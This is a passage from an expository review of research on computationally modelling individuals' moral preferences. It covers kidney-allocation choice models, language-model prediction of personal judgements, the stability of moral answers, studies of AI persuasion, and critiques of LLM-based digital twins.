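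When the decision-makers did use thresholds and similar rules, the two-stage model beat the weighted sum by four points. With real people it gained at most one point. Real people may decide more like a weighted sum than they think. But the test may also not have been sensitive enough to tell, because each fact in the first group could take only three values, such as 0, 1 or 2 dependents, which makes thresholds hard to detect.

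Many of the pairs were also easy. With four facts and three equally likely values for each, one patient is at least as good on every fact and better on at least one in 30 of every 81 random pairs, or 37%. Any model with the right direction of preference for each fact predicts those choices correctly, provided the person picks the better patient. A model that is right on all of them and scores 90% overall is right on about 84% of the pairs that require a trade-off.

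The model in the fifth row is relevant to the dispute about rules because it has no weights and judges a new pair by the five most similar past choices. It scored five points below the weighted sum in one group and seven in the other, so within this narrow domain people's verdicts seem to follow a pattern simpler than a collection of precedents. A particularist could fairly reply that the model measured similarity by comparing four or five numbers, which usually don't capture the similarity that matters between two cases.

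The two-stage model is attractive mainly because people can read it. In the version fitted to one real participant's choices, dependents and drinking mattered most, and past crimes hardly mattered. Having one dependent rather than none counted for much more than having two rather than one. Years of life counted only for patients without dependents. This reads like a description of how somebody thinks. A weighted sum fitted to the same choices had shown only which facts mattered most and which hardly mattered.

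There is little evidence, though, that the description is true of this participant. The model predicted 78% of the held-out choices correctly, compared with 76% for the weighted sum and 70% for a decision tree. Its two-point lead over the weighted sum amounts to two or three choices in a test of about 115, and the scores varied by four or five points depending on which choices the researchers held out. Nobody asked the participant whether the rules looked familiar, and Cousins and colleagues say that such user studies still have to be done.

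The study's best evidence for process fidelity comes from the invented decision-makers, whose rules the researchers knew. One gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, with some random noise added. The fitted editing rules correctly jumped between zero and one dependent and after six years of waiting. So the method can recover a threshold when one exists, at least from several hundred choices.

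### Twenty choices and a language model

Few people will answer hundreds of questions about kidneys. A language model might need fewer answers, since it already roughly models how the population chooses. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data from 132 people. Each had made 40 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers put 20 of a person's choices into the prompt and asked the language model to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They tried eight language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

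The examples made almost no difference on average. The eight language models got a mean of 58.6% right without examples and 58.4% with them, and random guessing would get 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about six points with the examples and reached 64%, while DeepSeek-V3 lost about six and fell to 54%.

The researchers also fitted two much simpler models to the same 20 choices from each person. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, correctly predicted 76.56% of the other 20 choices, and a small neural network predicted 82.44%. So the 20 choices contained information about the person that the language models failed to use.

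A second version of the task let people flip a coin instead of choosing. The next table gives results for both versions and for models the researchers trained on everyone's choices at once.

| Predictor | Two options | Two options and a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, no examples | 54–64% | 41–52% |
| Language models, 20 examples | 51–64% | 43–54% |
| Decision tree, one per person | 77% | 71% |
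| Small neural network, one per person | 82% | 76% |
| Decision tree, everyone pooled | 78% | 64% |
| Small neural network, everyone pooled | 77% | 67% |

The pooled models are the population baseline. With two options, the personal decision tree scored about a point lower than the pooled tree, which had no information about the particular person. The personal neural network scored about six points higher than the pooled one. This comparison is rough, because the pooled models learned from 30 choices per person and predicted the last 10, but it suggests that most of what the personal models got right was common to nearly everyone.

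When people could choose a coin flip, the personal models led by seven and ten points, probably because people differ more in how readily they choose the flip than in whom they would save. If so, a person's willingness to leave a question undecided is one of the more individual parts of their outlook, and the usual forced choice does not capture it.

One possible reason the language models did so badly is that they already had strong priorities, which twenty examples in a prompt may not be enough to shift. In another part of the study, both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the patients' health and drinking habits, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose patients with fewer dependents, while most people chose those with more.

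Fine-tuning had more effect. Qwen-3-14B, an open model, rose from 58% to 77% after training on the pooled choices, level with the other pooled models. But Dickerson and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model on one person's choices, so it is unclear whether that would work. The language models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one might make better use of 20 examples. The result is still a reason not to assume that a fluent system understands someone after reading a page of their past decisions.

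Fine-tuning did not teach the models when people hesitate. Before training, the open models never chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases the person had decided, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped. These were population models, so the result does not show how well a personal model would predict when one person would hesitate.

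### When the same person answers differently

The studies so far treat each answer as evidence of a fairly stable preference. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested that stability directly in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), and their experiments produced the data that Cousins and colleagues later modelled. In two studies, one with 30 participants and one with 82, people chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some pairs repeated in every session. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time on average. They changed them more often on pairs that they found difficult and took longer over.

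Changes like these limit how accurate any model can be. At the rates above, the limit for controversial pairs would be between 82% and 90%. The models of Cousins and colleagues were right on roughly 84% of pairs with a trade-off, by the estimate given earlier. Not every trade-off is controversial, so the models could probably have improved, but perhaps not by much. That would help explain why a more faithful model scored hardly any better than a weighted sum.

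Moral judgements about matters other than kidney allocation also change over time. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person can save several others. Participants rated the same acts three times, with six to eight days between sessions. A rating can shift from "somewhat wrong" to "very wrong" while the person still judges the act wrong, but a choice between two patients can only stay the same or reverse. The two kinds of study therefore measure instability differently, and their figures can't be compared directly.

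A modeller would learn more from either kind of study than from a single questionnaire. A model should predict an answer with confidence if a person gives it nine times out of ten, but should assign it a probability of 0.5 if she gives it only half the time. In the second case, a model that just picks one answer misrepresents her, even when the pick turns out to be right. Boerstler and colleagues had the data to tell these cases apart because they asked the same questions more than once. Most data on moral preferences come from studies that ask each question only once and so can't make this distinction.

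Repeated answers still don't reveal why somebody changed their answer. The interviewee who began counting working hours had thought of a new reason. Another person might switch because she was tired, or because she imagined the patient differently. A modeller would probably want to keep the change in the first case and ignore it in the other two, but the record shows only that the answer changed from A to B. The order of the answers helps a little, since a change of mind, unlike a lapse, should persist in later answers.

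### Separating values from mistakes

The difficulty would remain even if people never changed their answers. A person's choices depend on both her values and how well she turns them into choices, and an observer sees only the choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that observing behaviour is not enough to separate the two.

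They divided an agent into a reward function, which represents how much the agent values each outcome, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner may be perfectly rational or make any kind of mistake. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Everything a person does is therefore compatible with every possible set of values, given suitable assumptions about her errors.

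In the kidney example, a person with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 who tends to choose the patient with the higher score picks A with probability 0.38. If both weights are reversed to −0.1 and −0.5, she places a negative value on years of life and on having dependents, and the scores become −1.5 and −2.0. If she also tends to choose the patient with the lower score, the probability of picking A is again 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 0.38. The probabilities also match for every other pair of patients. We therefore could not tell from any number of kidney choices whether she is a decent person who mostly acts on her values or a malevolent person who reliably fails to act on hers.

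Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones like the malevolent version either, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. She might be perfectly rational and value exactly the choices she makes. She might value the opposite and be perfectly irrational. Or she might value nothing and merely behave this way. Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour. The sensible explanation, that she has certain values and is prone to certain mistakes, has to specify where the values stop and the mistakes begin, so it will usually be more complicated.

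We infer one another's values from behaviour all the time, but we rely on many assumptions about what people are like. The problem arises in realistic cases as well as absurd ones. Suppose two people's choices depend on whether a patient has any dependents, but not on how many. One has thought about it and believes that a child's loss is not made smaller or larger by a sibling's. The other cares about every child but, when reading quickly, notices only whether there are any. Their choices could be identical, and the two-stage model would learn the same editing rule for both, even though the rule is one of the first person's values and an error that the second would want to correct.

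A modeller has to add assumptions to infer a person's values from her choices. The Bradley-Terry formula already includes the assumption that people tend to choose the option they value more. This rules out the malevolent failure and fixes the ratio between the weights, but it also means that every consistent tendency is treated as a value. If someone regularly ranks obese patients lower because of a prejudice she would be ashamed of, that prejudice will appear in the fitted weight as one of her priorities.

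Another such assumption, complementarity, is that a patient's position on the screen cannot matter to anybody, so a habit of picking the patient on the left must be a mistake. Hardly anyone would object to that. The assumption that a person's values stay fixed for two weeks is more contentious, because every change of answer then counts as noise, including changes that came from thinking harder.

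The most useful assumption is probably that people can often recognise their own mistakes. A researcher could show the two people above a pair of patients, one with one dependent and the other with four, point out the numbers, and ask whether they stand by treating the patients alike. Only the first person would say yes. Their answers would distinguish the two people, which their choices alone can't do. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also covers speech, because speech is a kind of behaviour, so the researcher still has to assume that a considered answer is better evidence than a hurried one. Rawls made the same assumption when he counted only considered judgements.

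The rival explanations lead to the same predictions, so a hospital that only wanted to predict whom a committee member would pick could use the weights and ignore where they came from. The explanation matters when someone wants a model to decide as she would at her best, because that requires information about which of her choices she would take back.

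## Personal models of everyday moral judgement

Decisions about who should receive a kidney suit computational modelling because each case can be reduced to a few numbers. Everyday dilemmas are described in sentences, and their subjects vary. One might be about whether to cover for a colleague who has been leaving early to look after his mother, and the next about lending money to a brother. A model of one person therefore has to infer from the wording what is at stake, as well as estimate how much it matters to that person.

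Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, built personal models of everyday moral judgement. They took 600 dilemmas about relationships, social roles and public issues from an existing collection, and 200 people each answered yes or no to 300 of them. Ten of each person's dilemmas had an answer nearly everyone agrees on, which helped the researchers spot people who weren't paying attention.

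The researchers first trained a population model on the answers of 120 participants. The model was a version of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards and classifies text instead of holding conversations. They then made a copy of it for each participant and trained that copy further on about 200 of the person's answers, mixed with some of the pooled answers.

The population model correctly predicted 60.2% of individuals' held-out answers, and the individual models predicted 63.4%, though Deng and colleagues give the average gain as 2% in a caption. Most participants' models improved, so the gain is probably real on average, but it is small for the effort of giving 200 answers. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, a small neural network reached 82% accuracy after only 20 choices.

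The gain also depended on how much people disagreed about a dilemma. The individual models did better than the population model where disagreement was high, but slightly worse where it was low or medium. This makes sense because if 95% of people say yes, yes is the best guess for almost anyone, and a person's other answers can only pull a model away from it. When people split evenly, the population's answers don't favor either guess, so even weak evidence about the person helps.

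The population model's uncertainty about a dilemma had a correlation of only 0.01 with how much people disagreed about it, and the individual models raised this only to 0.13. This makes it hard to implement an obvious improvement, which is to use the population model for the dilemmas on which people agree and the individual model for the rest. A larger language model would probably interpret the dilemmas better, but how much the predictions could improve is unclear because the study did not measure the participants' test-retest consistency.

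Deng and colleagues also examined how participants differed. They described the dilemmas using named concepts, fitted a model of each person to those concepts, and found two groups, one in which loyalty mattered most and another in which who was responsible mattered most. The study did not ask participants whether this description of their moral outlook fitted them. The John Templeton Foundation is funding a project that aims for greater process fidelity. It combines people's decisions in hundreds of dilemmas with audio journals and values questionnaires to model how each person decides as well as what they choose.

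Another approach needs no training on the individual. *SOLAR* (2025) describes a system that searches a Reddit user's past record for material relevant to a new situation, then prompts GPT-4o to predict whether that user would find the behaviour acceptable. Two of the users called behaviour unacceptable less than 8% of the time. A model that always predicted "acceptable" would be right about them more than 92% of the time without having learned anything about what they object to. The researchers therefore used macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the rare verdict as much weight as the common one. The same model would score just under 0.5.

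### What a person sees in a text

Two people can answer a dilemma differently because they notice different things in it. In a story about a colleague, one person may see a question of honesty while the other sees a son looking after his mother. A model trained only on yes-or-no answers has to infer what each person noticed, because the answers don't record it.

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) models the values people see in social media posts rather than the decisions they make. In the study, 1,079 people in the United States each read 30 posts from a pool of 5,211 from the social network X. They rated how strongly each post expressed the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 values, including caring, achievement, tradition and humility, on a scale from 0 to 6. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw a strong concern for other people in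 it, and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell about others, while others saw hardly any humility in it.

Participants also answered 25 calibration questions, each about one value in one post. To choose these questions, the researchers ran a pilot in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, then used a statistical analysis to find the combinations of post and value that best captured how people differed. The final model predicted each person's ratings from their 25 answers and an estimate of the consensus, which came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts that most people rated alike.

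The next table shows how well predictors matched one person's ratings of a post, measured by rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two sets of ratings put the 19 values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
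| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o plus the person's 25 answers | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues emphasise that the personalised model beat the agreement between two people by 66%. Most of that improvement came from predicting the consensus well. The gain from personalisation is the difference between the last two rows, 0.040 or 14%. Some of that gain may have come from extra training data, because the final step also learned from individual ratings of 3,000 posts, while the fine-tuning used only 600. Repeating the final step without the 25 answers would show whether it did, but their comparisons don't include this test.

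The correlations are all low, partly because most ratings are zero, so small disagreements lower the correlation a lot. If two people each see only one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree about the other 17 values.

For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. So what people perceive seems to be connected with the rest of their outlook. But a person can see tradition in a post without caring about tradition, and a model of what she sees doesn't show what she would count as a reason. The list of values also came from the researchers rather than from her. The test used new posts but not new people, so it is unclear how well 25 answers would work for someone new.

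### Choosing questions that divide two people

In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues took a pair of participants, selected the dilemmas on which their individual models predicted different answers, and checked what the two people actually said.

The pairs disagreed on 43% of these dilemmas, compared with 37% of those chosen by a model that had not been trained on anybody's answers. When they disagreed, each person took the side their own model had predicted 77% of the time, compared with 48%. The difference in disagreement rates is hard to interpret, because Deng and colleagues also describe the comparison set as a random selection, and they don't report how many pairs took part.

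We can use these figures to calculate how often the models were right. If two models predict opposite answers and the two people give the same answer, exactly one model is correct.

| Outcome | Chosen by individual models | Comparison set | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two disagreed, as predicted | 33% | 18% | Both |
| The two disagreed, the other way round | 10% | 19% | Neither |
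| The two agreed | 57% | 63% | One of two |

For the individual models, 33% plus half of 57% is about 62%, close to the 63.4% in the first experiment. For the comparison set, the same calculation gives 49%, no better than chance. The second experiment therefore seems to have measured the same modest accuracy in a different way. It also shows that questions that divide two particular people are hard to find, since the pairs agreed on more than half of the dilemmas meant to divide them.

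Deng and colleagues showed that the models could pick questions on which people already differed. They call this manipulation and conclude that simple models can "effectively manipulate human choices". But a friend who knows a married couple well could also pick questions on which they differ, without changing either one's mind. The models gave participants no arguments or hints, and nobody measured participants' views before and after. One passage even reads as if the researchers already had the answers when the models selected the questions, in which case the models can't have influenced those answers.

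Selecting questions can be a form of power. Someone who wanted two committee members to see each other as opponents could keep putting divisive cases on the agenda and leave out the many on which they agree. It is reasonable to worry that this would work, but the experiment didn't measure how the participants came to see each other.

### Does knowing someone's values help to persuade them?

A personal moral model would be more dangerous if it helped someone change the views of the person it represents. Experiments can test this, and most of the recent ones have found that personal information makes persuasion only a little more effective.

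The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Giving the models personal information about participants increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much. The personal information included people's initial opinions and their own explanations of them, which are arguably closer to a moral outlook than age or party. Instructing the models to reframe their arguments in moral terms worked less well than simply instructing them to be as persuasive as possible.

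Smaller studies could easily miss an effect of half a point. In two experiments with about 1,800 people each, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages from GPT-4 moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so this result doesn't contradict a half-point gain.

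One well-known result seemed to go the other way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it knew its opponent's age, gender, education, party and similar facts. They withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* of September 2026 because of a calculation error. The personal facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the true effect could be large or zero. People still often quote the study's figure of 81.2%, but it compares GPT-4 using personal facts with human debaters who had none, so it combines the effect of the facts with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person.

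None of these systems had a measured profile of the person's moral values. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues came closer by matching messages about climate change to each participant's actual top moral value. In three experiments with 3,455 participants, this modestly increased concern about the climate and related outcomes. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. If so, a generic appeal to compassion already suits most people, and a personal model can add little. It might add more if it captured what people care about after compassion, or which of two values they would give up.

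A wrong model of a person could be worse than none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong sort of recipient did worse in both. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, point out that researchers often compare matched messages with mismatched ones, and so can't separate the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching. A persuader who relied on individual models as weak as those of Deng and colleagues would presumably send many mismatched messages.

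Persuaders may also learn what someone values as they talk. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied a Reddit forum where people post opinions and publicly credit anyone who changes their mind. The values the two sides expressed in the opening exchange did not predict success, but those expressed over the whole conversation did. Each standard deviation of extra distance between the two sides' values was associated with about one-third lower odds of success. Perhaps the successful commenters noticed what the other person cared about and appealed to it. But the measure includes what the original posters wrote later, so people who are being won over could equally have started to talk like the person persuading them.

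Conversations with a language model can also shift people's answers about their own values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking through dilemmas with a language model moved people's priorities towards personal goals such as achievement by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, a small to medium effect, in the same direction for all three language models. The shift had disappeared when participants later answered the same questions without a language model. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports changes that did last, so it is not settled how long such effects persist. Either way, a person who has just talked to a chatbot may describe values that are not quite her usual ones, and a model built from those answers would preserve them. Anyone who collects data this way should probably repeat the questions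 some days later, without a chatbot conversation just beforehand.

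## Simulating a whole person from surveys and interviews

The individual models described so far mostly learn a person's answers to one kind of question and predict more answers of that kind. A digital twin starts from a general record of someone's life and opinions and is meant to answer whatever a researcher asks, including questions on subjects the record doesn't cover. If twins worked well, one long conversation with the nurse could replace the several hundred kidney choices used to model her.

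### From an interview to a simulated answer

The best-known digital twins are those of Park and colleagues. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 US adults each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The researchers took the script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study, partly because it wasn't written with their tests in mind. The script covers childhood, family, health, money, the police, politics and religion, but contains no moral dilemmas. Participants had about ten minutes to tell their life story and 80 seconds to answer "What do you value the most in your life?" The interviewer also asked each person about 82 follow-up questions.

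Afterwards the participants answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To make a twin, the researchers put a person's transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt. They added up to four survey questions with their options and told the model to answer "exactly as this person would" by returning one of the options word for word. For other twins, they used the person's answers to the rest of the survey, either alone or with the transcript. Each twin is therefore just a file about a person plus an instruction to imitate them. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park compared the result to a good friend or a therapist guessing how somebody would answer.

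### What the 85% meant

The first version of the study appeared in 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o. Its headline, as Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* put it, was that the twins replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This is easy to misread as the share of answers the twins got right. It is that share divided by the participants' own consistency:

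normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's test-retest consistency

In the current version of the study, GPT-4o twins built from interviews get 65.6% of participants' answers right. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again, so the twins are about 83% as accurate as the participants themselves. The small drop from 85% is probably due to removing 27 survey questions that largely repeated questions from the interview.

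Dividing by consistency raises every score. Always naming the sample's most common answer, which is right 59.3% of the time, would earn a normalised accuracy of 75%, and random guessing would get 44%. The 83% is therefore only eight points above a method that predicts the same answers for all 1,052 people. GPT-4o twins given only demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party) scored 71%, which is below that method.

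Park and colleagues have since rebuilt the twins with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the raw share of survey answers that each kind of twin got right.

| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

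The newer model did about four points better in every row, including the row where it knew almost nothing about the person. The lead of the best-informed twins over the demographic ones hardly moved, from 12.1 points to 12.4. Claude Opus 5.5 seems to know more about how Americans answer surveys, but it doesn't get noticeably more out of one person's record. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the GPT-4o prompts included extra notes and step-by-step instructions.)

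Longer interviews also add little accuracy. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the newer interview twins still predicted 67.1% of answers correctly, compared with 69.4% from the full transcripts. A conventional statistical method trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 72.6% without using any interviews. The twins' main advantage is that they can attempt questions nobody has answered yet.

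The twins were worse at predicting choices in games played for money. In one game, participants decided how to split $5 with a stranger, and others tested trust and cooperation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins given both interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when money is at stake. A moral outlook consists of judgements more than conduct, so this failure doesn't rule out modelling one, but it is a reason not to infer how generously someone will act from an interview transcript.

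Three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Other academics can apply for access to the survey answers and the twins' predictions, which would let them recheck the scores. They can't rebuild the interview twins because the interviews remain private.

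### Twins on unfamiliar questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported less favorable results using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes in total, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions with each person's full record, about 128,000 characters, in its prompt.

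Accuracy in this study measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. The correlations are calculated across people for each question.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's generic answer) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
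| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, thinking skills and spending improved accuracy by 0.002 compared with the 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answers improved correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

One measure can improve without the other, as happened here. Suppose four people rate how wrong it is to eat meat, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

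| Person | Own rating | Generic prediction | Twin's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Dev | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Average error | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both methods have an accuracy of 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. The generic prediction doesn't distinguish between the four people, while the twins' ratings put them in the right order and correlate with their actual ratings at 0.99. The twins would be useful for finding out which of the four objects most to eating meat. But they would misrepresent each person's view, because every twin rates eating meat as more wrong than the person does. Ana thinks it is hardly wrong, for example, but her twin's rating is in the middle of the scale.

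Subtracting 1.5 from each twin's prediction would cut the average error to 0.5 and raise accuracy to 0.92. But working out that correction requires some real people's answers to the same question, and twins are often used to answer questions that nobody has been asked.

### Five distortions

The Peng team also described five ways in which the twins misrepresent people. The team calls the most basic one insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the model's generic answers (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252).

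I would not count the narrow spread as a separate failing, at least when the aim is to predict individuals.

If predictions correlate with people's answers at only 0.2, squared error is lowest when the predictions are spread about a fifth as widely as the real answers. A good predictor with little information therefore guesses near the middle. Widening the spread without better information would make the twins' answers as a group look more realistic, but the typical twin would match its own person less closely.

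Stereotyping is harder to excuse. The twins with full records differed from the twins with only demographic facts by 0.132 on average, about half their distance from the actual people. Some difference between these two distances is unavoidable, because outputs of the same model share its tendencies and no predictor can capture the random part of a person's answer. Still, most of the information the twins used seems to have been in the 14 demographic facts.

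The other three distortions concern who gets misrepresented and in which direction:

- *Representation bias*: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance.
- *Ideological bias*: twins were more likely than their humans to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- *Hyper-rationality*: twins knew facts that their humans didn't, and avoided some of the reasoning errors people make. They did show a strong default effect (a tendency to stick with whatever option is preselected) in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one, probably because the classic was in the model's training text.

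Park and colleagues ran several of these tests on their own twins. Twins given only demographic facts failed in much the same way as Peng's. Twins given interviews and survey answers matched the person they simulated on 73% of answers and the model's generic answers on 64%. The spread of their answers was 87% of the human spread, up from 70%, but they were no less hyper-rational in the money games.

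A newer model is probably not the main reason for the better results. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but the ordinary GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off still gave the best overall results, at a correlation of 0.232. The bigger difference is how close the record was to the questions. Park's survey-based twins had access to a person's view of sex between young teenagers when predicting their view of sex before marriage. Peng's twins had to predict opinions about news articles and job adverts from personality tests and pricing questions.

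*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* supports this explanation. In its tests on a personality questionnaire, twins given only the part of a person's record most relevant to the traits predicted answers nearly as well as twins given the whole record, and twins given only demographic facts did worse. The study also found that, in every comparison, the link between some questions and the underlying traits differed in strength between twins and people, and was often stronger in twins. An identical trait score may therefore not mean quite the same thing for a twin and its human.

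### Low error and unusual people

Average error can also hide which people a twin gets wrong. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The researchers converted the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and compared them with the users' real scores.

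GPT-4's predictions of openness, which covers curiosity and imagination, were off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for a random draw from the general population's scores. This doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4 learned anything from the posts, because two of the small models did slightly better, at 0.47, without seeing any. The median user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rates everyone as open-minded will do well on average while badly misdescribing the people who aren't. GPT-4's error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter.

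Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's true trait scores and asked for questionnaire answers that matched them. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. Most of these models couldn't reliably use the relevant facts about a person even when given them, so finding those facts in text is only part of the difficulty.

The models were old, and the posts averaged under 900 words per person. Park and colleagues' twins, which used a newer model and far more material, had an average trait error of 0.47, compared with 0.65 for a method that gives everyone the sample average. But the choice of measure matters. Twins given only demographic facts also had an error of 0.65, yet their predicted profiles correlated with people's real ones at 0.73. As with correlations across one person's survey answers, a high correlation here doesn't necessarily reflect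 anything specific to that person.

People with unusual moral views most need a model of their own. A population model can stand in for someone with conventional views with little loss, but it would miss nearly everything that makes the outlook of a strict pacifist, or of someone who thinks eating eggs is as bad as theft, worth representing.

### Moral and political attitudes

Few of these results concern moral judgement directly, and the ones that do are mixed. The General Social Survey includes some moral questions, such as whether sex before marriage is wrong, and Park's twins given both interviews and survey answers outperformed the other prompted twins in every section of the survey. On attitudes, though, a person's other survey answers were more useful than the interview, perhaps because the interviews revealed less about attitudes. In an analysis of 200 transcripts, interviewees stated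 or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. They stated the answer outright for just 1% of the attitude questions.

The model has to infer views the person never stated from their general position. It predicted one participant's view of the death penalty from the remark "I am very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations". That inference is reasonable, but it will be wrong for any progressive who supports the death penalty. Participants' attitudes correlated with their political ideology at 0.26 on average, compared with 0.57 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.38 for twins given the most information. Even with the most information, the twins overstate how closely people's opinions follow their politics, which removes some of the combinations of views that make an outlook individual.

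Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes and on questions where one answer is more socially respectable. Correlations were higher on questions about conflict and helping others, so moral questions aren't all difficult to model. But a bias towards respectable answers is a serious fault in a model of someone's morals, because their less respectable opinions are part of their outlook too.

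In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, the twins' clearest moral failure involves omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, compared with between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins built on five different language models. Many philosophers would defend some distinction between doing harm and allowing it, so calling this tendency a bias takes a side. Whether or not it is a bias, twins that nearly all accept the vaccine fail to reproduce a consideration that a large minority of people act on.

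The same study compared which words people and language models associate with terms from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty. The resulting networks shared fewer than half of their words. The models were small or older, and the study compared whole populations, so the result can't show that any particular twin has the wrong associations. But it suggests that a model can associate a familiar moral word with somewhat different words than people do.

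The pull towards average and demographic answers seen in studies of personality and consumer choice probably carries over to moral judgments, because it appears in several kinds of question and has a general cause: the model falls back on information about people in general when the record doesn't settle the answer. The accuracy scores don't carry over. A trait score averages a dozen answers, so errors in different directions partly cancel, whereas a verdict on whether the young father should have waited is a single answer. A twin that picks the same survey options as a person may still give different reasons.

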